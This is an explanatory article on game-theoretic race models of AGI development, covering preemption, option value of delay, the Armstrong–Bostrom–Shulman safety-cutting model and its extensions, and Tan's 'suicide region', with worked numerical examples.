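# Race models of AGI development and when early deployment becomes rational

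## What a race model contains

A race model is a simplified mathematical account of a contest in which several parties develop the same technology and the first to finish gains more than the others. Economists built the first race models to study patents and the adoption of new machinery. In the past decade or so, researchers have applied them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could perform every cognitive task people can. They want to know when a developer acting only in its own interest has good reason to deploy such a system before it is safe.

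In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competing firms supported him. One obstacle to such a slowdown, according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, is that each firm may reason that a rival will press ahead if it slows down. Researchers can use a race model to check when that reasoning holds.

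### The parts of a game

Race models belong to game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. AGI race models often have just two players, which may be companies or states. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising firms, while Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, writes about "sovereign agents". In a timing model, each player chooses when to deploy. In other models, players vary their speed of development over time, or decide once how much effort to put into safety.

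A race model assigns each player a numerical payoff for every combination of choices. The payoff covers everything the player cares about, putting money, military power and the harm from a disaster on one scale. When outcomes are uncertain, the models use the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A deployment with an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 150 has an expected payoff of 80 − 30 = 50, and a risk-neutral player values it the same as a certain 50. Tan assumes that players are risk-neutral, which is common practice in economics but a bolder assumption when the possible loss is the ruin of a society rather than a failed product.

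A model must also specify what each player knows when it chooses. In the simplest case, both players know all the payoffs and see each other's moves immediately. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, studied races in which each competitor has private information that changes over time, as when firms improve their inventions out of their rivals' sight. A firm must then decide whether to move without knowing how much progress its rival has made.

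A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow lane and one keeps left, the other does best to keep left too, and the same is true for keeping right. This game therefore has two equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur. An equilibrium can also be bad for both players, even though neither can improve on it by acting alone.

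When players move in sequence, theorists solve the game by backward induction. They work out what a player would do at the last move, then find the best move for the player before, who foresees that choice, and continue back to the start. This rules out empty threats. Suppose a firm warns that it will enter a market at a ruinous loss if its rival enters first. Once the rival has entered, the firm would only hurt itself by following through, so a rival who reasons backward ignores the warning. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player would gain by changing strategy at any point the game could reach.

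This way of modelling a race comes from work on patents. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) used backward induction to study races too costly for both firms to run to the end. They showed that a firm with even a tiny head start can drive its rival out if the rival cannot leap ahead. If the rival can leap ahead, because research goes in stages or because each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, both may keep competing.

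### Terms for a race to AGI

Tan considers a stronger system than the definition of AGI above requires, one that significantly surpasses people in every economically relevant field. Such a system is misaligned if it pursues objectives incompatible with human welfare. In the models, the resulting harm is a shared catastrophe because it falls on every player, including any who had no part in the deployment.

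The safety level measures how well the world is protected against catastrophe. In Tan's model, it is the probability that the system is aligned, which rises with time spent on safety research, but with diminishing returns. A safety level of 0.9 leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh instead treat safety as a benchmark that rises at a steady rate, with danger arising whenever the most capable system gets ahead of it.

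A race is winner-takes-all if the follower gets little or none of the gains. Tan defends this assumption for AGI by arguing that its first owner would come to dominate all rivals in research, military power and the economy. In a milder race, the follower still gets a worthwhile share.

Theorists use the word "leader" in different ways. In timing models, including Tan's, the leader is the player who deploys first, and the follower is the player who has not deployed at that point. Fudenberg and Koh, like the patent-race theorists, use "leader" for the firm that is currently ahead. A firm can be ahead and still let its rival deploy first, so it is better to use "leader" and "follower" for the order of deployment, and "frontrunner" and "laggard" for the players currently ahead and behind in capability. The word has a third meaning in the economics of oligopoly, where a Stackelberg leader is a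 player who commits to a choice before the other chooses.

Preemptive deployment means deploying earlier than one would without a rival, so that the rival does not deploy first. Unlike a preemptive military attack, which damages the rival by bombing its missile silos or sabotaging its data centres, it leaves the rival's equipment alone. Tan contrasts it with a nuclear first strike. A state that refrains from striking preserves the status quo as long as each side could credibly retaliate, whereas a developer that refrains from deploying leaves its rival free to deploy.

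### Preemption without a catastrophe

Competition can bring a decision forward even when nothing dangerous is at stake. Reinganum (1981), in *On the Diffusion of New Technology*, described the basic trade-off for two firms considering a new technology. A firm that adopts first profits at its rival's expense but may pay more than if it had waited. In Reinganum's model, the firms commit to adoption dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let each firm watch the other and react, and reached a different result.

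Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, restates their model in terms of three payoffs that depend on t, the date of the first adoption. The leader gets L(t). The follower gets F(t) and adopts at the later date that suits it best. If both adopt at once, each gets M(t), which is the lowest of the three as long as a follower would prefer to wait. At first the technology is so expensive that following pays more than leading, but as the cost falls, leading comes to pay more.

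Some invented numbers show what follows. Let the payoff from leading rise smoothly through the values below and stop rising after year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting first | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Following | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Advantage of adopting first | −4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A firm with no rival waits until year 4 and gets 12. Suppose there is a second firm with the same payoffs. If the first firm plans to adopt in year 4, the second does better by adopting a day earlier, for slightly less than 12, than by following, for 6. The first firm can foresee this and does better by adopting a day before that. The same reasoning applies at every date when leading is worth more than 6, including year 3, when it is worth 10. It stops applying in year 2, when leading and following are worth the same and neither firm gains by adopting earlier. So one firm adopts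 in year 2, the other follows, and both get 6. Neither can do better by waiting, because its rival would immediately adopt first.

Rivalry has eliminated the advantage of going first. A firm that could have had 12 gets 6, and the follower is no better off than if the leader had waited until year 4. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization. The threat of preemption makes the first adoption happen earlier, at the point where leading and following are worth the same.

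The argument works only if firms can move a moment before each other. If they could act only once a year, and a coin toss decided who counted as first when both adopted together, the undercutting would stop in year 3. Adopting together in year 4 would be worth 9 to each firm on average, less than the 10 from adopting alone in year 3. But adopting together in year 3 would be worth 8, more than the 6 from adopting alone in year 2, so neither firm would move earlier. Steg proved that as the interval between possible moves shrinks towards zero, the symmetric equilibrium converges on Fudenberg and Tirole's.

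Two limits of the result matter more for AGI. The first is that it holds for two firms but does not generally extend to more. The second is that, as Fudenberg and Tirole found, if the gain from preemption is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, at the same time. In Steg's version, the condition is that waiting for the joint date is worth at least as much to each firm as leading at any earlier time. Suppose the two firms above could adopt together in year 5 for a payoff of 13 each. Neither would have a reason to adopt earlier, since leading never yields more than 12. Yet adoption in year 2 would still be an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to adopt then gains nothing by waiting.

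### The value of waiting

Uncertainty gives a firm another reason to wait. When a step is irreversible and its value is still unclear, a firm that delays can drop the project if it gets bad news. Economists call this benefit the option value of delay, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy later.

Suppose a firm can invest 100 in a project that will turn out next year to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal probability. Investing today has an expected payoff of 110 − 100 = 10. Waiting a year and investing only in the good case yields 80 half the time, or 40 on average, ignoring the small loss from the delay. The firm should wait, even though investing today would be profitable. But if there is a probability p that a rival takes the project in the meantime and leaves nothing, waiting is worth 40 × (1 − p), which is better than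 investing today only if p is below 75%.

Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied this balance for two firms pursuing the same patent, whose value fluctuates randomly. Once a firm pays the fixed cost of a research project, it has a constant chance per unit of time of making the discovery, and the first firm to make it gets the whole patent.

Weeds's 2000 working paper derives the rule that a firm with no rival should invest once the patent's value reaches b/(b − 1) times the value at which the project breaks even. If the patent's value has no trend, b = ½(1 + √(1 + 8r/σ²)), where r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility of the value. At an interest rate of 5%, the firm waits until the patent is worth about 1.9 times the break-even value if volatility is 20% a year, and about 3.3 times if it is 40%.

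Competition can eliminate this margin. If discovery comes almost immediately after investment, the first firm to invest is almost certain to win, and in equilibrium it invests as soon as the project breaks even. If discovery takes time, the first firm may still lose, and its investment also prompts its rival to invest sooner. Because the first investment sets off a patent race, both firms may prefer to delay. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who keep together at a moderate pace until one starts to sprint near the end. In the equilibrium where both firms delay, they wait longer than a lone firm would.

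Joint delay is possible only if the value of leading never exceeds the value of waiting for the best joint date. Otherwise, one firm will preempt. Weeds's numerical results show joint delay becoming more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, when discovery is slower and when the interest rate is higher, since a higher rate reduces the present value of a postponed cost. But even where joint delay is possible, there is also a preemptive equilibrium, in which each firm moves early only because it fears the other will. Weeds calls this "somewhat irrational", since both would earn more by waiting, and expects the firms to settle on the equilibrium that is best for both. That forecast is reasonable if the firms trust each other to see the situation the same way, but less reliable otherwise.

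### The dispute over shared catastrophe

In these older models, a failed project harms only the firm that undertook it. A misaligned AGI would harm the follower as much as the leader, and theorists disagree about how this affects the race. Tan argues that the size of the danger has no bearing on when the players deploy, because the follower suffers the catastrophe too and can't protect itself by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, and find that a high enough risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing. Tan also acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

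Race models differ on whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe restrains the race, partly because they make different assumptions about what the rival will do if one side waits. Tan models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default, while Abraham and colleagues model players who can still choose whether to start one.

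## Why competing developers choose less safety

A developer can pull ahead in a race by taking fewer precautions as well as by deploying earlier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model in which each team decides once how careful to be, and one team always builds the AI. The model doesn't include time, so it can't show when a team would deploy, but it does show why teams that all fear a disaster may still make one likely.

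### The choice each team faces

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. No other team deploys an AI.

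The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, a team that does this beats even the most capable team that takes full precautions. If μ is 10, two teams differ in capability by 3.3 on average, and the extra 1 usually doesn't change which team wins.

A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between the teams. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster.

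In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that enmity can be high even without dislike, if the technology would give the winner so much power that losing is dangerous. In a race to build a new fighter jet, enmity would be low even between bitter rivals, because losing would change little. Hostility still matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

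### When no team knows its capability

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation in AI research, where organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is. Without this information, all the teams are in the same position, so in the symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

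Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, so it wins the races it would have lost by less than ε, which have probability ε/μ. In those races its expected payoff is s instead of (1 − e)s, an improvement of es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. This costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

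es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions.

Teams choose less safety as enmity between them rises, because winning matters more to them. They also choose less safety as the number of teams grows. A small cut in safety is still just as likely to change who wins, but each team is less likely to be the one whose AI is deployed, so it expects less harm from its own carelessness.

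Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 choose s = 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those cases, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions (s = 1), each would get 0.5. But either team could then gain by reducing its s by a small amount ε. Its better chance of winning would raise its expected payoff by about ε, while the added risk of disaster would lower it by about ε/2.

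### When teams know more

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', strong teams take more precautions than weak ones, because they are more likely to win and so have more to lose from a failure. With two teams, suppose each chooses a safety level of k times its capability x. Its score is then (1 − k)x, and cutting safety by ε lets it beat any rival up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. The expected gain from the cut is kx × e × ε/((1 − k)μ). The expected loss is ε times x/μ, the team's probability of winning without the cut. The two are equal when ke = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). For n teams, the safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

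At e = 1, a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. The stronger team always wins. When μ = 1, the winner's capability averages two thirds and its safety level averages one third, so the probability of disaster is two thirds.

When all capabilities are public, the choice depends on the margin Δ between the frontrunner and the second team. If the frontrunner chooses safety s, the second team can draw level by choosing s − Δ and win by going slightly lower, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the frontrunner win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently es > Δ. The frontrunner can therefore choose safety up to s = Δ/e and still win, but above that level the second team would overtake it.

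A frontrunner with a longer lead chooses more safety. With e = 0.6 and a margin of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, and winning at that level would give it a payoff of 0.2, the same as losing. With a margin of 0.6 or more, the frontrunner can take full precautions and still win.

The table gives the probability of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

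| Teams, enmity and μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where true information does harm. They write in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, but their formulas don't always support this. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, public information is safer than private information.

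Under private information, only weak teams take large risks, so a dangerous winner appears only when every team is weak. Under public information, the frontrunner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however capable both are. As μ grows, the chance that all teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so public information eventually becomes more dangerous even at moderate enmity. At e = 0.5 and μ = 2, the two-team risk is 0.19 under private information and 0.23 under public information.

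Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case in the table. Under public information, the average margin between the top two teams shrinks from a third of μ to a sixth, which leaves the frontrunner less room for precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which industry fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. More teams make the race safer in one situation, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. At e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk then falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. If capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

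### How the size of the disaster enters

The model has no separate number for how bad a disaster is, because Armstrong and colleagues set every team's payoff from disaster to 0. But the size of the disaster affects enmity. Suppose winning is worth W, a rival's success is worth L, and a disaster costs D. Rescaling these so that winning is worth 1 and disaster 0 gives

e = (W − L)/(W + D).

Let W be 100 and L be 0, as in a winner-takes-all race. If a disaster only destroys the prize, D is 0 and e is 1. If each team also loses 100, e falls to 0.5, and if each loses 900, e falls to 0.1. For two teams with public information and μ = 1, the probability of disaster in these three cases is 0.67, 0.42 and 0.10.

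So a greater shared danger does make these teams more careful, contrary to Tan's claim about timing. This is because a team can overtake a more capable rival only by being less safe than that rival, which replaces a smaller chance of disaster with a larger one. The worse the disaster, the more the team stands to lose by doing this. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove a version of this result for their own model, in which expected safety never falls as the average harm from a disaster rises.

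However, the extra care that competing teams take doesn't fully offset the greater damage a disaster would do. In the example, the expected harm (the probability of disaster times the damage it does) is about 42 when the damage is 100 and about 87 when it is 900. As the damage grows further, the expected harm levels off near 100, the value of the prize.

The most alarming figures in the table assume an enmity of 1, which means that a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. That is plausible if the disaster is a failed product, but if it is human extinction, the team would have to consider its rival's success equally terrible. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, so that a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave such cases out. The formula for uninformed teams still works above 1. At e = 2 and μ = 1, two teams would choose a safety level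 of 0.25, and three races in four would end in disaster.

### What the model leaves out

The teams choose once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. But teams that can watch and respond to each other could also reward restraint, which would make ignorance about capabilities somewhat less desirable. In the continuing race that Fudenberg and Koh study, hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

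Teams in this model also cannot stay out of the race. Each team chooses only how carefully to build, and even a team that takes full precautions is still building the AI. A team that would rather nobody built it therefore cannot act on that preference, and the teams cannot all choose to wait.

The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested that developers might need some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective in the real world at all. If so, the first precautions would raise a team's score, and no team would have reason to drop them. The model's result that teams take no precautions when μ is close to 0 would then no longer hold. Teams might still have reason to drop precautions that guard only against rare disasters, since a system can work well without them until a disaster happens.

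### Adding luck

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker side win by luck. They consider two states developing a dangerous military technology, with capability, safety, enmity and scores as before. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one. They expect m to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology improves on an existing one.

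Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners when chance may decide the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that with no information or private information, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in an extremely indecisive one. In their simulations, risk rises steeply at first, then declines slightly once the decisiveness parameter m passes 20.

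Luck also changes how information affects safety. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information. But in the main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. The danger under public information comes from close races, where a small cut in safety can decide the winner, and a little luck quickly makes that cut less useful. Luck is slower to change the behaviour of states that know they are weak, which are largely the source of danger under private information.

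Public information is clearly worse only when a decisive race also has high enmity or a large role for capability. The original model is the most decisive race possible, yet public information is the safer condition in it at e = 0.5 and μ = 1. At the values in the main example, the original formulas give 0.49 for both conditions, so the difference that appears above m = 6 must almost disappear as m keeps growing.

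Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles. Under the model, the United States might have given up if it had known for certain that it was far behind. Because it could only guess, it built missiles rapidly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example of a close race with public information. After Sputnik's launch in October 1957 revealed how far the Soviet Union had come, the United States prioritised its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later.

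The development of the atomic bomb illustrates the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose sharply while the share spent on safety fell.

These cases illustrate the model better than they test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its conditions and did not measure the risk in each. Building many missiles also differs from cutting safety to be first with a new technology. In the case of the bomb, enmity rose over the same period because the United States entered the war in December 1941, and this could explain the change as well as decisiveness does.

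A further extension drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real programmes run dangerous tests along the way, and a loser's tests can go wrong too. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety, between one half and one, and the loser's for the rest. If neither state knows any capability, and luck plays no part, the equilibrium becomes

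s = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(2e).

Each state takes less care when the danger comes from both states rather than only from the winner. With e = 1 and μ = 1, safety falls from 0.5 when only the winner's precautions count to 0.25 when both states' precautions count equally. In the second case, part of each state's effort makes its rival's victory safer, and a state gains nothing from that at maximum enmity (e = 1).

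### Adding time

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait to deploy until they understand the technology better. There are three levels of knowledge, and in each period a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. In each period it can also deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy with no risk and certain success. A disaster gives each state −1; otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, with e below 1. These payoffs use the original model's scale, shifted down by one.

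In some race models, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. States may prefer a weaker version of the technology when the most powerful one is very dangerous. If the powerful version becomes somewhat safer, they switch to it, even though it is still riskier than the weaker one. This is risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes go faster.

In the first example, with e = 0.3, the most powerful version ends the race 95% of the time, through victory or disaster. The weaker version ends it half the time and carries a 5% risk of disaster. Each state has a 25% chance per period of moving up a stage of knowledge. Suppose both states are at the second stage. If the most powerful version has a 22% risk of disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both deploy the weaker one, and about 9% of races end in disaster. If safety research cuts the 22% risk to 18%, each state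 would do better by deploying the most powerful version against a rival that deploys the weaker one, so the cautious equilibrium disappears. Both then deploy the most powerful version, and about 19% of races end in disaster. The research makes the race safer than it was before only if it cuts the most powerful version's risk below about 8%.

Stafford and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs between evenly matched states when the weaker version is safe enough and its chance of ending the race is neither too low nor too high. Their calculations show the same pattern over a wide range of values when one state is ahead. They assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium. In the example, it is also an equilibrium for both states to deploy the most powerful version even at a 22% risk, because each would do so if it expected the other to. If states already expect this of each other,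 safety research can't make them less cautious, so any improvement in safety helps.

More enmity between states never lowers the risk in the model. High enmity also makes risk compensation less of a problem, because very hostile states deploy the most powerful version anyway.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a long lead is not always safe, whereas it is in the original model with public information. When two level states both wait for the risk-free version, each loses the race half the time. Losing lowers a state's payoff by e, so waiting lowers it by e/2 on average. A state that deploys the weaker version now ends the race with probability p and avoids that reduction, but it also causes a disaster with probability δ, which lowers its payoff by 1. Deploying early is worthwhile only if pe/2 > δ, or pe > 2δ.

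Below that threshold, neither state deploys early, and there is no risk of disaster whether they are level or not. Somewhat above it, level states deploy the weaker version but a laggard still holds back, so the race is more dangerous when the states are level. When pe is higher still, the laggard deploys too. It can deploy only the version it has just learned to build, so it runs a greater risk than it would after catching up, and the race is now safer when the states are level. The proof assumes that the weaker version is fairly safe, that the most powerful version has an intermediate risk, and that knowledge advances either very slowly or very quickly.

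The most dangerous trailing developer is therefore a hostile one that still has a real chance of winning. A developer too far behind to win gives up, and one that has caught up can compete with less risk. People seem to respond similarly to falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

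## Why deploying first can be rational at an expected loss

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that overtakes a more capable rival always adds to the danger. If the danger is instead the same whoever deploys, a player that expects its rival to deploy at any moment adds nothing to the danger by going first, however terrible the disaster would be. Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025), revised in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a timing model on this idea.

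Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI when the option value of delay should be large for a technology as uncertain as AGI. They are doing so even though the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tan argues that delay loses its option value when it can't protect a player from its rival's failure.

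### The payoffs

Two players can each deploy an AGI, and the game ends when one does. The payoffs depend on five quantities. The values on the right are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of an aligned AGI at the time of deployment | 100 |
| π | Probability that the AGI is aligned | 0.8 |
| D | Cost of a catastrophe to each player | 500 |
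| I | Investment the leader must make | 10 |
| S | Follower's share of V | 0 |

Tan's formula for the probability of alignment is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed at which the players learn. If λ is 0.2 per year, π reaches 0.5 after about 3.5 years, 0.8 after 8 years and 0.95 after 15.

If the AGI is aligned, the leader gets its share of the value. If it is misaligned, both players pay D. The payoffs are therefore:

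Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

In the example, the leader's expected payoff is 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and the follower's is 0 − 100 = −100. A player who is sure that its rival is about to deploy therefore does better to deploy first, because this reduces its expected loss by 70.

### Why the cost of catastrophe drops out

The preemption threshold is the value of V at which leading and following pay the same. To find it, Tan sets the two payoffs equal:

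(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears on both sides, so it cancels. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV = I, which gives

V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

In the example, the threshold is 10/0.8 = 12.5 and doesn't depend on D, each player's loss in a catastrophe. If that loss were 5,000 instead of 500, the expected payoff would be −930 for leading and −1,000 for following, and the difference would still be 70. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It also holds when a catastrophe would hurt one player more than the other, since each player compares only its own two payoffs.

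The formula applies when the follower's share, S, is less than half. As S approaches one half, the leader's advantage shrinks and the threshold rises without limit, so Tan proposes sharing the prize.

Unlike its severity, the probability of a catastrophe does not cancel. The players still care about it because the leader gets the prize only if the AGI is aligned. Tan therefore goes slightly too far in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which says that in such a race "the rational move is to ignore the risk". With S = 0, leading is better than following when πV is greater than I. At V = 100 and I = 10, this is true whenever π is above 0.1, so a player would prefer to follow only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 90%.

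Rivalry eliminates the advantage of going first, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption race, but the result is worse here. At V = 12.5, the leader's expected gain of 10 only just covers its investment, so both players get −100 because they bear the full danger with no profit to offset it.

The argument is stronger if the investment comes before the decision to deploy. Only the leader pays I in Tan's model, but a real developer has usually spent most of the money by the time its system is ready. If both players have already paid I, leading is better than following at any positive V. This result doesn't depend on Tan's assumption that players are risk-neutral. The leader and the follower face the same loss with the same probability, but only the leader has a chance at the prize, so even a very cautious player would prefer to lead.

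Tan's payoffs also leave out the follower's loss of sovereignty, which he emphasises in his prose. In a world with an aligned AGI, the follower gets its share of V, which is never negative. Suppose instead that living under a dominant rival reduced the follower's payoff by 50. The expected payoff from following would then be −0.8 × 50 − 100 = −140, and the advantage of leading would rise from 70 to 110.

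Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Beyond a critical market size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's result therefore doesn't depend on the details of his payoffs. But Dziuda's explanation, like Tan's, assumes that the other firms are racing.

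### The suicide region

The preemption threshold shows when leading is better than following, but not when deployment is worthwhile in itself. For that, the leader's payoff must be above zero. Setting it equal to zero gives the break-even threshold, which Tan calls the survival threshold:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

In the example, this is (10 + 100)/0.8 = 137.5. If V is between 12.5 and 137.5, as with the example's V of 100, leading is better than following but still has a negative expected payoff. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

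Each player gets zero if nobody deploys. Inside the region, both players would prefer this to deploying, and each deploys only because it expects the other to. Critics dispute this expectation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but calls such certainty implausible.

The region widens as D grows. In the example, each additional 100 of D raises the break-even threshold by 25 but leaves the preemption threshold at 12.5. When the danger is greater, the players still deploy at the same values of V, but they now expect a loss at some values where deployment used to be profitable.

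The published algebra contains two slips, neither of which affects this conclusion. Tan states that the region exists when D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π). But the gap between the two thresholds can't depend on the current value of V. The region exists when the preemption threshold is below the break-even threshold:

I/((1 − 2S)π) < (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

Multiplying out gives I(1 − S) < (1 − 2S)(I + (1 − π)D), and therefore

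D > SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

Kapelko (2026) proves this version in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, which proposes funding safety research through a levy on cooperation between developers. When S = 0, the region exists whenever a catastrophe has any chance of happening and would do any harm. If the follower gets a fifth of the value and the other numbers stay the same, D must exceed 16.7 for the region to exist. When S = 0, Tan's printed condition instead tests whether deployment at the current V would be a loss. At V = 100, it would be a loss if D exceeded 350.

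Tan also defines the width of the region as the preemption threshold minus the break-even threshold and says that this grows with D. The subtraction is reversed. The width is the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold, which does grow with D.

Tan places the present race between the United States and China inside the region. As evidence, he cites that AI investment accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, and that in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of highly capable systems. These events fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the players think deployment is worth the risk. In the example, a player who believed that π was 0.99 would expect 99 − 5 − 10 = 84 from leading, and would deploy without any pressure from a rival. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what the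 players believe about π and D, and Tan says that neither quantity is observable in practice.

He also describes D as potentially unbounded. The cancellation works for any finite D, however large, but if D were infinite, leading and following would both be worth minus infinity, and the model couldn't rank them.

### What would be best for both players

A leader that waits for the break-even threshold still deploys too early from the point of view of both players together, because it doesn't count the harm to the follower. Tan imagines a social planner who maximises the sum of the two payoffs:

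πV − 2(1 − π)D − I

The follower's share S has disappeared because it only moves value from one player to the other. Setting the sum to zero gives the social threshold:

V = (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π

In the example this is (10 + 200)/0.8 = 262.5. If V has reached only 200, deployment is worth 160 − 100 − 10 = 50 to the leader and −100 to the follower, so the leader gains while the two together lose 50. Tan concludes that voluntary safety measures can't close the gap, even if every developer takes full account of its own risk.

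The next table shows how the three thresholds change as safety research advances, with I = 10, D = 500 and S = 0.

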